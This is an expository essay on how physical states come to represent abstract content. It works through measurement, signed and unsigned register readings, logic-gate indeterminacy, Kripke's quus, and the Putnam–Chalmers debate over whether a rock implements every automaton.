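# How physical states come to represent abstract concepts: structure-preserving mappings, interpretation and symbol grounding

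## What it means for a state to represent something

A representation is something that stands for, or is about, something else. A road map stands for a region, the numeral 5 stands for a number, and most cognitive scientists hold that some patterns of firing in a brain stand for places, objects or quantities. Every physical system is always in some configuration, whether it is the pattern of sand on a beach, the voltages of a computer's transistors or the firing rates of a brain's neurons. But nobody supposes that the sand is about anything, so a configuration must meet some further condition to represent something. Philosophers have long debated what that condition is.

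A state can resemble something without representing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) retells an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to resemble Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or had any other causal contact with him, and it does not intend to draw him. Putnam concluded that the trail does not depict Churchill, although a passer-by might take it as a portrait.

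Philosophers call the physical state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. Ink in the shape of a 5, ink in the shape of a V and a pattern of voltages can all be vehicles for the same content, the number five. The V can also stand for a letter, so one vehicle can have several contents. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan assigns the causal powers to the vehicle. For example, a voltage opens or closes the next transistor whatever it stands for. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines vehicles as potential carriers of content, so a researcher can call a pattern of neural firing a vehicle before deciding what it represents, or whether it represents anything.

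Content can also be *derived* or *original*. The ant's trail has derived content, which comes from the passer-by who interprets it, just as the content of ink marks comes from readers. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen extended this idea to scientific models in 2006. On their view, a salt shaker can represent Madagascar as soon as someone at the table stipulates that it does, and models get their content from minds in a similar way. Derived content must ultimately come from something with original content. For Callender and Cohen, that source is mental states, which they leave to the philosophy of mind to explain. But a brain is also a physical system, so we still need to explain how its states can represent anything.

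### Mappings that preserve structure

One candidate for the missing condition is shared structure, which can be defined exactly. In mathematics, a structure is a set of objects together with some relations among them. The structure depends only on which objects stand in which relations, not on what the objects or relations are in themselves. An operation such as addition also fits this definition, since "a plus b equals c" is a relation among three things.

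Take a structure A with a relation R, and a structure B with a corresponding relation S.

- A **homomorphism** is a function f from A to B such that whenever R holds among some objects of A, S holds among their images in B. For operations this means that f(a ∘ b) = f(a) ∗ f(b), where ∘ is the operation in A and ∗ the one in B. Several objects of A may share one image.
- An **isomorphism** is a homomorphism that pairs the objects of A and B one to one, with none left over on either side, and whose inverse is a homomorphism as well. R then holds in A exactly where S holds in B.
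- An **automorphism** is an isomorphism from a structure to itself. It relabels the objects and leaves every relation intact.

Swapping every whole number n, positive or negative, for −n is a simple example of an automorphism. Since −(a + b) = (−a) + (−b), every true sum stays true, and nobody who knew only the pattern of sums could tell 3 from −3. If the relation "less than" is added to the structure, the swap no longer works, because 2 is less than 3 but −2 is not less than −3. *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument* (2019) describes the same effect for directions on a map. A bare vector space can represent those directions in infinitely many equally good ways, and each further relation among the vectors reduces that freedom.

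### Rods and their lengths

Measurement offers a case in which one can check everything by hand. Bennett and Miller (2023), in *The Conventionality of Real-Valued Quantities*, set it out with rigid rods. Lay two rods side by side with one end of each aligned, and see whether either sticks out at the other end. Write a ≽ b if a is at least as long as b. Then lay rods end to end, and write a ∘ b for the joined pair. A length scale is a function L from rods to numbers that meets two conditions:

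a ≽ b exactly when L(a) ≥ L(b)

L(a ∘ b) = L(a) + L(b)

The first condition is slightly stricter than a homomorphism requires, since it preserves order in both directions. The mapping is still many-to-one, because two different rods can have the same length.

Such a function need not exist. Mixing water at 20 degrees with more water at 20 degrees does not produce water at 40 degrees, so temperature has no scale that turns mixing into addition. Bennett and Miller restate a theorem from the measurement literature that rods have a scale in the positive real numbers exactly when they meet seven conditions. These conditions concern how rods behave, and rods could have failed to meet them. For example, joining a rod to another must always give something longer than the first, and enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, must match or exceed the length of any long one.

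The scale preserves the order of the rods and the effect of joining them. It omits their colour, weight and material, and it does not distinguish between rods of equal length or record the order of joining, since a ∘ b and b ∘ a get the same number. The numbers also have features that the rods may lack. The real numbers include irrational ones such as the square root of 2, but if any two rods are whole multiples of some smaller rod, fractions would be enough. Bennett and Miller warn against assuming that the rods have all the structure of the richer number system.

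The choice of numbers is also partly a matter of convention. Changing from centimetres to inches divides every length by 2.54, which is an automorphism of the positive real numbers with their order and addition, so nothing about the rods makes one unit more correct than the other. Joining need not be represented by addition either. Someone could assign to each rod the number 2 raised to the power of its length in centimetres, so that rods of 3 and 4 centimetres get 8 and 16, and the joined rod of 7 centimetres gets 128, which is 8 times 16. Joining the same rods then corresponds to multiplication.

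This way of thinking about measurement has lost its central place in philosophy. One reason, Baccelli (2018) reports in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint*, is that critics find it a poor description of what scientists do when they measure. That criticism does not affect the mathematics of the mapping, which is what matters here.

### Working on the stand-in

Suppose rod a measures 30 centimetres and rod b 45, and someone wants to know whether the two together will bridge a gap of 80. Without fetching the rods, they can add the numbers to get 75 and conclude that the joined rods will fall 5 centimetres short. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, see the main value of measurement in moving this way from things to numbers, through a calculation, and back to a fact about the things. In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer introduced the term *surrogative reasoning* for the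 general practice of reasoning about a stand-in and transferring the conclusion to what it stands for. It works because the mapping preserves certain relations, and only for reasoning that relies on those relations. The product of 30 and 45, for example, corresponds to no way of laying the two rods end to end.

Without such a mapping, one can still declare that the salt shaker represents Madagascar, but studying it will teach nobody anything about Madagascar. Even when a mapping exists, it is of little help to someone who does not know it. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation* (2025), discusses a sea chart from the Marshall Islands, a lattice of sticks with shells tied on at some of the crossings. The shells stand for islands, and their arrangement with the sticks shows how islands distort the pattern of ocean swells. Most people would take the chart for an ornament. It does not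 contain the code that links it to the sea, which sailors learned from one another.

### Why numbers are a hard case

Many everyday signs seem to get their content from their causes. Smoke is a sign of fire because fire produces it, and the metal strip in an old thermostat indicates temperature because heat bends it. A state of a brain or a machine cannot come to represent the number seven directly in this way, because on the usual view numbers are abstract objects that have no location in space or time and cause nothing.

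Seven apples can have effects, but the apples do the causing, so a state they reliably produce could equally be about apples, fruit or a crowded table. Negative numbers are even harder to explain causally, because there are no collections of minus seven apples. Shared structure looks attractive because it requires no causal contact. If a system combines its states in the pattern in which addition combines numbers, then one of those states occupies the place that seven occupies among the numbers. Some philosophers of mathematics hold that mathematics is only the study of structures. On their view, a state with the right place in the pattern is about as close to seven as anything could be.

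### Direction, error and abundance

Shared structure alone does not fully explain representation. A photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. Isomorphism cannot account for this difference because it runs both ways. Every structure is also isomorphic to itself, though few things represent themselves. A homomorphism has a direction, but not always the direction of representation. When a carpenter uses numbers to learn about rods, the numbers represent the rods. A child who puts a 3-rod and a 4-rod together to find the sum is using the rods to represent numbers. The function L maps rods to numbers in both cases.

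Representations can also be wrong. A street plan that puts the station on the wrong side of the river is still a plan of the town, though a bad one. If being isomorphic to the town were what made it a plan of the town, the mistake would stop it from being one. Theories based on statistical dependence face a similar difficulty. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several sciences use the word "representation", describes a person in prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet the system's internal states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's and carry as much information about it, so a theory based only on statistical dependence cannot account for the error.

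Shared structure is also too common to be enough for representation. A swinging pendulum and an electric circuit with a capacitor and a coil have the same mathematical form, but neither is about the other. Mathematicians worked out non-Euclidean geometry long before Einstein used it, but they did not thereby describe gravity. Moreover, one can give any set with enough members any structure by choosing suitable relations among its members.

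### Bartels's reply

Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, answered these objections by arguing that a homomorphism determines only what a thing could represent, which Bartels calls its content. A person's intention or a causal process determines which object is the actual target.

A street plan might fit the layouts of two towns, Ashby and Barton. Both belong to the content that the mapping makes available. If a visitor uses the plan in Ashby, it represents Ashby correctly. If the visitor uses it in a third town, which it does not fit, it misrepresents that town. If it also does not fit a fourth town, but nobody has ever used it there, it does not represent that town at all. The theory thus distinguishes error from non-representation, as it should. The choice of target also gives representation its direction, from plan to town. The abundance of mappings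 is less of a problem too, because the first half of the theory should produce a long list of possible targets.

The drawback is that representation then seems to depend mostly on the choice of target. Pero and Suárez use the third town to argue this in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism* (2016). The plan represents that town, though badly, without a homomorphism, so a homomorphism cannot be necessary for representation. They also describe a mistake between two towns on the list. A confused visitor takes the plan, which was drawn for Ashby, for a plan of Barton. It fits Barton perfectly, so no structural fact reveals the error. Ghins, who defends the structural view, denies that this is an error, because users are free to assign targets, much as speakers are free to assign names. On his view, if someone decides to use a photograph of their grandmother as a photograph of their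 great-aunt, it becomes one, and is merely inaccurate about her nose. That seems right for photographs, but it is much harder to apply to a nervous system, where nobody chooses the target.

Pero and Suárez add a formal objection. Models leave things out, but even the weakest structure-preserving mapping, a homomorphism, must carry every relation of the target over to the model. For example, the model of a gas as a swarm of tiny elastic balls has nothing that corresponds to the gas's ability to conduct heat. A defender can reply that one drops the unwanted relations first and maps what remains, as was done with the colour of the rods. This works, but someone or something then has to select the relations, and Pero and Suárez note that every real object has many structures, perhaps infinitely many. So structure explains why a stand-in is useful, and it sets a standard of accuracy once something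 else has fixed the target and the relations.

### Three answers

Philosophers have looked for the missing condition in three places. The first answer adds use to structure. In the version that Artiga (2026) examines, a state represents because a system exploits the match between its own states and the world to accomplish some task. This excludes the pendulum and the circuit, since neither uses its match with the other. The second answer is that a state represents because someone takes it to, as with the salt shaker and the stick chart, but it is then hard to say what makes the interpreter's own states represent. Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, found a similar split in the philosophy of science, between theories that stress objective relations such as isomorphism and theories that stress what people do with a model. The third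 answer is that a state represents because it is connected to the world through causes, reliable correlation or a history of learning or evolution. Such a connection could provide content without an interpreter, which is what anyone troubled by the symbol grounding problem (how a system's symbols could mean anything to the system itself) wants, but a theory of this kind must also explain how states can misrepresent and how they can represent numbers. The answers can also be combined, since Bartels's theory is a version of the first with a gap that either of the other two can fill.

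## A number stored in a computer register

A register is a small store inside a processor that holds a fixed number of bits, each a voltage that is either high or low. Engineers usually write 1 for high and 0 for low. Suppose an eight-bit register holds 11111011. On the *unsigned* reading, the places stand for 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from left to right, so the pattern means 251. Most computers store negative numbers in a format called *two's complement*, which differs only in that the leftmost place stands for −128. The same pattern then means −5.

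Suppose the machine now adds 7, which is 00000111 in both formats. The circuit adds column by column from the right, carrying as in school arithmetic, but discards any carry out of the leftmost column. The register then holds 00000010, or 2. This is correct on the signed reading, since −5 + 7 = 2. On the unsigned reading, the sum should be 258, and 2 is what remains after subtracting 256. This is addition modulo 256, which works like a clock face with 256 hours. The two readings of a pattern are always either equal or 256 apart, so they fall on the same hour, and the same adder works for both.

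Comparison depends on whether the pattern is read as 251 or −5, because 251 is greater than 7 and −5 is less. An unsigned comparison finds the leftmost column in which the two patterns differ and counts the pattern with the 1 as greater. A signed comparison does the same, except that if the patterns differ in the first column on the left, it counts the pattern with the 1 as smaller. Processors offer both comparisons, and the programmer, or the software that translates the code, has to select one. Addition alone is compatible with both readings, as it was with both 3 and −3 earlier, but each type of comparison fits only one.

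### Encode, run, decode

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, describe the relation between the circuit and the sum with a square diagram. Numbers lie along its top edge and voltages along its bottom edge. The numbers −5 and 7 stand at the top left. Going down the left side *encodes* them, which means setting the voltages of two registers. Along the bottom edge the circuit runs until its voltages settle into a new pattern, and going up the right side *decodes* that pattern as 2. The other route stays on the top edge and simply adds −5 and 7. The diagram *commutes* if both routes arrive at the same number:

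decode(run(encode(a, b))) = a + b

The rods and their lengths met much the same condition, with joining in place of the circuit.

An engineer testing a new chip works out both routes and compares them. Someone using the chip takes only the lower route, because the answer is what they want to find out. Horsman and colleagues therefore define physical computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. A later statement of the theory, *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015), ties a computer to a specific domain of inputs. In the register's signed format, for example, 100 + 100 comes out as −56, so the diagram for ordinary addition commutes only for inputs whose sum is between −128 and 127.

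On this account, a circuit that nobody encodes into or decodes from is not computing, even if its voltages change exactly as they would in use. Horsman and colleagues compare it to an Egyptian inscription in the centuries when no one could read hieroglyphs, which could have communicated something but did not. Every computation therefore needs an entity that encodes and decodes. This entity need not be human or conscious, and one computer can do this for another. They insist that its presence is a matter of fact. An observer watching a student with a calculator can test whether the student is putting problems in and reading answers out. A cat that walks over a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation is not solving one, because it lacks the capacity for that kind of encoding. People who carry out steps of a computation may not qualify either. The original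 "computers" were groups of people who each performed small repetitive calculations, and those with no access to the encoding or decoding were parts of the machine.

The requirement is useful because it excludes codes made up afterwards to fit whatever a stone or a soap bubble happened to do, which predict nothing. Putnam's argument that a rock runs every program relies on such codes. But the account is incomplete as a theory of representation. Horsman and colleagues borrow the relation between physical things and abstract descriptions from physics, where it plainly exists, and leave its nature to philosophers of science. Like any appeal to an interpreter, their account also doesn't explain what makes the entity's own states represent numbers.

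### Swapping high and low

Using a high voltage for 1 is a convention, and an engineer could reverse it without changing the hardware. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe a gate, a component with two inputs and one output. Its low voltages lie between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, and its high voltages between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

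| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High read as 1 | High read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table for AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The fifth is the truth table for OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example around 1950. Fresco and colleagues conclude that the gate alone does not determine which of the two functions it computes.

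Some circuits compute the same function whichever voltage counts as 1. A NOT gate does, because it turns high into low and low into high. Logicians call such functions *self-dual*, and any circuit built entirely from self-dual parts is self-dual too.

An eight-bit adder computes almost the same function if we swap which voltage counts as 1 and which as 0. Each column receives three bits, two from the numbers n and m and one carried from the column to its right. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these bits are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two are. Both rules still hold after the swap. But the rightmost column has no column to its right, so its incoming carry is always 0, which in hardware can be a wire held at low voltage. When low counts as 1, that wire supplies a constant carry of 1, and the circuit computes n + m + 1 modulo 256.

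The algebra confirms it. A pattern that used to mean x now means 255 − x. If the new readings of the inputs are n and m, the old ones were 255 − n and 255 − m. The circuit adds these, and the new reading of its output is

255 − (255 − n + 255 − m) = n + m − 255

which is n + m + 1 modulo 256. In the running example the unsigned inputs now read 4 and 248, and the output reads 253.

Addition works again if the user reverses the voltages and then adds 1 to every decoded number. The three patterns then stand for 5, −7 and −2, and 5 + (−7) is −2. This reading replaces each number by its negative, which is an automorphism of clock arithmetic, as it was of the whole numbers. There are 128 such automorphisms, because multiplying every number by any odd number modulo 256 also leaves every sum correct. So even a diagram for addition that commutes perfectly does not determine which number a given pattern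 stands for.

An adder's operation need not be interpreted as addition, as was also true of the rods. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that reading each x as 2 to the power x turns an adder into a multiplier. Slide rules use the same principle. Sliding one scale along the other adds two lengths, and the scales are marked so that the combined length gives the product of the two numbers.

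All these cases keep the division between high and low and change only what high and low stand for. Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish them from cases in which the division itself can shift. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) imagines a gate with three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes AND if medium counts as low, and OR if medium counts as high. He pairs it with another three-level gate, which computes XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) if medium counts as low, and OR if medium counts as high. Since an AND gate and an XOR gate together add two one-bit numbers, the pair is a small adder when medium counts as low and two OR gates when it counts as high.

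### Content, mechanism or context

Shagrir argues that which function a device computes depends at least partly on what its voltages represent. A device can implement several functions at once, but scientists explaining how it performs a task typically credit it with only one, and with a different one if the task changes. The voltages alone cannot determine which one, since they support all the candidates equally. The specific contents don't matter, only which voltages share the same content. If low and medium both represent apples and high represents oranges, the three-level gate computes AND, and it would still compute AND if the fruits were swapped.

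That argument deals with how voltages are grouped, but it does not help when someone reverses the labels on a two-level gate, because the groups stay the same. Shagrir extends it to this case in a later comment, *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. He considers a gate connected to an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. The gate's output is high if either input is high. In one setup, high voltages represent contact, so a high output represents contact on at least one side, and the gate computes OR. In the other, low voltages represent contact. The output is low only if both inputs are low, so a low output represents contact on both sides, and the same gate computes AND.

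Piccinini (2008) holds in *Computation without Representation* that a mechanism's function fixes what it computes, without appeal to content. That function can include how the mechanism interacts with its surroundings, such as a keyboard and display or an animal's senses and muscles. The arm fits this account well. In one setup it moves when either sensor registers contact, in the other only when both do, and pressing the sensors shows this difference.

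Shagrir replies in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that the movements can be as ambiguous as the voltages. Suppose that a high output causes a large movement, a medium output a small one and a low output none. Whether the gate computes AND or OR then depends on whether a small movement counts as moving. This is a good objection to considering only muscle movements, but it is less clearly a good one once effects in the environment are included, because a small movement may fail to reach the food. Shagrir concedes that a function extending into the environment might settle every case, but says that nobody has yet shown how.

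Other philosophers deny that a choice is necessary. Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo identify the computation with the gate's full behaviour at all three voltage levels, which is more basic than either AND or OR. Shagrir objects that two sensors could perform the same task by computing AND, but on this view they would count as computationally different if one had a third voltage level irrelevant to the task. Fresco and colleagues accept the indeterminacy and think it may even be useful, since a brain could use one circuit for several purposes.

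In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla argues that a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it, and that what a model describes depends on how scientists and engineers use it. Only some models require the system to represent anything. A model of a lift controller mentions buttons, doors and floors, so a lift can satisfy it without representing anything, but a model containing the instruction "add 1 to the number in register n" describes a machine that represents numbers. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other in a society that uses base 13. Each machine receives the numerals 115 and 20 and produces 15. In base 10, 15 is the correct remainder when 115 is divided by 20. In base 13, the three numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, and the correct remainder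 would be 5. So only the first machine computes remainders, although the two are physically identical.

Piccinini can reply that both machines manipulate strings of digits by the same rule, and that this rule is the computation. Rescorla, in *Physical Computation*, a review of Piccinini's 2015 book, accepts that a machine can compute with meaningless strings. But he objects that a computer adds numbers only if it represents them, and that people build computers for such tasks. Much of this disagreement is about which description to call "computation". The rule for digits is not enough to make a register hold −5, as the 128 relabellings show. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that even mechanistic accounts depend on an observer's choice of states, boundaries and mapping. This seems right for the labels on the voltages, but the observer does not supply everything,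 because once the labels are fixed, no one can change the circuit's sums just by choosing to.

### Plus and quus

A further doubt arises even when everyone agrees on the labels. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke defined a function called *quus*, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both plus and quus. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant plus all along, so that the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5.

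Quus is easy to exclude for the eight-bit adder. The circuit has a settled response to each of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, including pairs that nobody has ever entered, and for 68 and 57 it would produce 125. Rescorla's definition of implementation covers what a system would do in each state as well as what it has done. But this does not exclude a function that differs from ordinary addition only when the sum is too large for the register. Addition modulo 256 is such a function, and the circuit follows it without exception. Judged by its behaviour alone, the device does not compute ordinary addition. More memory raises the limit but does not remove it. Horsman and colleagues note that a machine with a million bytes of memory cannot represent an arbitrary number a billion digits long.

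One reply is that the engineers designed the circuit to add and accepted the wrap-around at 256 as a limitation. As evidence, many processors set a separate bit, called a flag, when a sum overflows. The flag would have little point if people only ever wanted sums modulo 256. For some uses, such as certain checksums, they do want the sum modulo 256, and then 2 is the correct answer to 251 + 7.

Appealing to design also explains how a chip can be wrong. Horsman and colleagues mention the Intel Pentium processor, whose first version had a flaw in its circuitry for arithmetic with fractions. The chip reliably gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, because the mistake was in its design. It was wrong only by the standard of what its makers and buyers wanted it to do, since judged by its own dispositions it was correctly computing some function close to division. Kripke made the same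 point about machines in general, that what counts as a malfunction depends on the designer's intentions. That is a good answer for chips, but it assumes that the designer meant plus and not quus, which is what Kripke had asked about in the first place.

The other reply is that an idealised version of the device, with unlimited memory and no faults, would give the true sum of any two numbers. The adder's design makes this plausible, because every column follows the same rule, and with a ninth column of the same kind 251 + 7 would come out as 258. But the circuit could also be extended with columns that behave differently, and it would then compute a function similar to quus. Preferring the uniform extension because it yields addition would be circular. A defender can say instead that it is simpler, or that it repeats a mechanism already present, and this seems a reasonable ground for choosing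 between two hypotheses about a machine. It is weaker as an account of what the machine represents, because an engineer who wants a checksum can use the same eight columns without considering a ninth. Rescorla takes the stricter view that a finite machine does not literally implement a model with infinite memory, however useful the model is. It implements a variant with a large but limited memory.

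### What the users and the circuit contribute

In a greenhouse controller, a thermometer sets a register to 11111011 when the temperature is five degrees below zero, and the program switches on the heater if the register compares as less than 7. With a signed comparison the heater comes on, but with an unsigned one it stays off and the plants freeze. The choice of comparison therefore affects the plants even though nobody reads the register. Of the 128 relabellings that preserve addition, only the one that changes nothing also preserves the signed order, so an adder and a signed comparison together restrict the possible readings far more than an adder does alone. The connection to the heater fixes which output of the comparison counts as "less".

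This part comes from the hardware, and no stipulation could replace it. If the owner declares that 11111011 stands for 12, the heater will still come on, and the circuit's sums will no longer be useful. The owner and the engineers contributed the rest. They decided that one step in the register should correspond to one degree Celsius, chose the signed comparison, and set the standard by which a cold greenhouse counts as a fault.

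## A rock that runs every program

The wiring of the greenhouse controller limits what its voltages can stand for. A rock has no wiring, but in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that a rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. He was arguing against functionalism, here the view that to have a mind is to run the right computation. If a rock runs them all, then either the rock has a mind or running the right computation is not enough. Putnam concluded that it is not enough. The philosopher John Searle made a similar claim about a wall and a word-processing program, and there is a corresponding theorem for neural networks.

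### Putnam's proof

The theorem concerns *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. The simplest take no input. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and its rule is that A leads to B and B leads to A, so over seven steps it runs ABABABA. On what philosophers now call the *simple mapping account*, a physical system *implements* an automaton if some mapping takes its physical states to the automaton's states, and the physical states follow one another as the rule requires.

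A rock looks unchanged between 12:00 and 12:07, but its particles are always moving. A complete description of those particles at one instant is the rock's exact state. Putnam argued that an ordinary object is never in the same exact state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps changing it. The proof then takes three steps.

1. Let s1 be the set of all exact states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let s2 be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Since no exact state occurs twice, none belongs to two of these sets.
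2. Say that the rock is in state a whenever its exact state belongs to s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it belongs to s2, s4 or s6.
3. Map a to A and b to B.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Automaton state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock therefore runs ABABABA. The same argument works for other automata. For one that cycles through three states, we could group s1, s4 and s7 as A, s2 and s5 as B, and s3 and s6 as C.

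Ordinary physical states are often groupings, as Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, so being a grouping does not stop "s1, s3, s5 or s7" from being a genuine physical state. A rock can have the same thermal energy in countless microscopic arrangements, and a computer's states group together many different electrical signals. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that would exclude such states, and looks for the mistake elsewhere.

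### What would have happened otherwise

According to Chalmers, Putnam's mapping copies one run of the automaton but not what the automaton would have done in other circumstances. This omission causes two problems.

The transitions that did occur were not reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled slightly and might have entered an exact state that belongs to none of the seven sets. Putnam's argument that each state of the rock determined the next also relied on the conditions around the rock during the following minute. Chalmers replies that including those conditions is no more interesting than fixing the next state directly.

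The other problem is that most automata have states that a given run never reaches. Suppose Putnam's automaton also has states C and D, where C leads to D and D leads to C. If it starts in A, it will never enter C or D. Even so, a system implements this automaton only if it would have gone into D had it been in C. Putnam's mapping doesn't specify which states of the rock count as C.

Chalmers therefore strengthened the definition. A physical system implements an automaton if there is a mapping from its physical states onto all the automaton's states such that, for every rule P → Q:

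if the system is, or were to be, in a state that maps to P, this causes it to go into a state that maps to Q.

Putnam had already dismissed a similar demand because he thought claims about what would have happened rest on vague judgements about which imaginary situations are most like the actual one. Chalmers's condition avoids such judgements because, like a law of nature, it covers all or nearly all situations in which the system is in the given state. The eight-bit adder meets this condition.

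### A clock, a dial and a list of inputs

Chalmers then found that a slightly better equipped rock meets the stronger definition as well. It needs a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whichever position someone puts it. Write [2, 1] for the state in which the clock is at its second tick and the dial is in position 1. The automaton with states A, B, C and D then has this mapping:

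| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial in position 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial in position 2 | C | D | C | D |

The system runs ABAB if the dial is in position 1, and would have run CDCD if the dial had been in position 2. The clock makes every transition reliable. An automaton with more unreached states needs more dial positions, and the clock must never run out of new states. Most physical systems contain something that can serve as a dial, such as a mark on a rock, and Sprevak notes that putting a wristwatch inside the system could supply both the dial and the clock.

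Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Like a wind-up toy, such an automaton can follow only one path from each starting state, and that path eventually repeats. An automaton with input can branch, because its next state also depends on the input it receives.

Putnam's claim about rocks covers only automata without input and output. For automata with input and output, he claimed that a system implements every automaton whose pattern of inputs and outputs it shares, whatever happens inside it. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists only in being disposed to behave in certain ways. Chalmers illustrates the claim with two devices. One prints zero whatever number it receives. The other does a long calculation to test whether the number is prime, then prints zero either way. The devices behave identically,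 but it seems absurd to say that the first one tests for primes.

Putnam's construction does not show that a device that always prints zero implements the prime tester, because it covers only the inputs that actually arrived. Adding a clock and a dial does not help, since they go through the same states whatever the input. Chalmers found that adding an *input memory* does help. This is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a paper strip that lists them. Suppose the strip shows that the device received 7 and that two further steps have passed. We work out what the prime tester would be doing at that point, perhaps dividing 7 by 3, and label the strip's state accordingly. Since no two histories leave the same strip, the labels never conflict, and they are correct both for inputs that arrived and for those that did not. With a dial to cover the prime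 tester's remaining states, the device implements the prime tester. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

### States with independent parts

Chalmers's solution was the *combinatorial state automaton*, in which each state is a list of components [S1, S2, …, Sn]. Each component has its own rule for determining its next value from the current values of the components and the input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component.

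An eight-bit register that counts up by one at each step is an example. Its components are the bits, and a bit changes exactly when all the bits to its right are 1. If we ignore the components, a mapping can assign physical states to each of the counter's 256 states separately. A mapping that includes them can only determine which physical states of each bit's region count as 0 and which as 1. These sixteen choices fix the reading of all 256 combinations, and each combination must then lead to the right successor. If one does not, we cannot relabel it alone, because changing what counts as 1 in one region changes the reading of many other combinations too.

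This also defeats the paper strip. Suppose we give each region a strip that records only its own past and any inputs. Whether the third bit from the right should change depends on the two bits to its right. If someone resets those two regions, the third region goes into the same physical state it would have entered anyway, although the rule may now require a different value. To avoid this, every region must record the states of all the regions at every step. Even with three regions, each record then triples in length at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. Chalmers concludes that no practically possible system could implement a complex combinatorial automaton by such a trick.

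He admits that an impossibly large system could still meet his definition, though he thinks it should not count. One remedy he suggests is to require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He also accepts that every system implements at least the trivial automaton with a single state. *Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?* defends a similar position. It keeps the condition about what would have happened and accepts that every deterministic physical system computes something. On this view, observers can choose which true description of a system to use, but their choice does not affect which descriptions are true.

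### Sprevak's objections

Dividing a state into components makes a difference only if each component must correspond to something separate in the physical system. Sprevak shows this by turning each list of component values into a single number. For example, [1, 0, 2] becomes 2¹ × 3⁰ × 5², or 50. Every list gets a different number, so the result is an ordinary automaton with the same states and transitions, and the earlier tricks work on it.

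Chalmers requires components to occupy separate regions of space, but in real computers they do not always do so. Different radio frequencies can carry different components through the same place. Some early computers stored numbers as pulses that passed one after another through the same stretch of a tube of mercury. Chalmers himself had raised a similar worry about virtual memory, in which a component can move from one physical location to another.

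Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not enough. By Putnam's argument, each of several neighbouring regions of a rock implements any automaton we like, and we can treat what happens at their shared borders as the inputs and outputs that connect them. Together, the regions then appear to implement any combinatorial automaton. This works for a single run, but the regions must also be able to respond correctly to combinations that never occur. Sprevak says this is not hard to add but does not show how, and Chalmers's calculation about growing records suggests that it is very hard.

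Another objection is that translating other computers into combinatorial automata loses distinctions between their parts. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has a control unit that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Computer scientists distinguish the control unit from the data on the tape, but Chalmers's translation turns both into entries in one long list.

Sprevak proposes that parts are independent because of what they represent. That may be right, but it would make implementation depend on representation, so we could not explain what a brain's states represent by first establishing which computation the brain implements.

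### Neither more nor less information

In *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems*, Anderson and Piccinini (2017) graded computational descriptions by how much they require of a physical system, and argued that the most sensational claims about computing rocks rely on descriptions that require little. They developed this work into the *robust mapping account* in their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*. The account's central condition, in their summary, is that the physical states carry exactly the same information about the unfolding computation as the computational states they map to.

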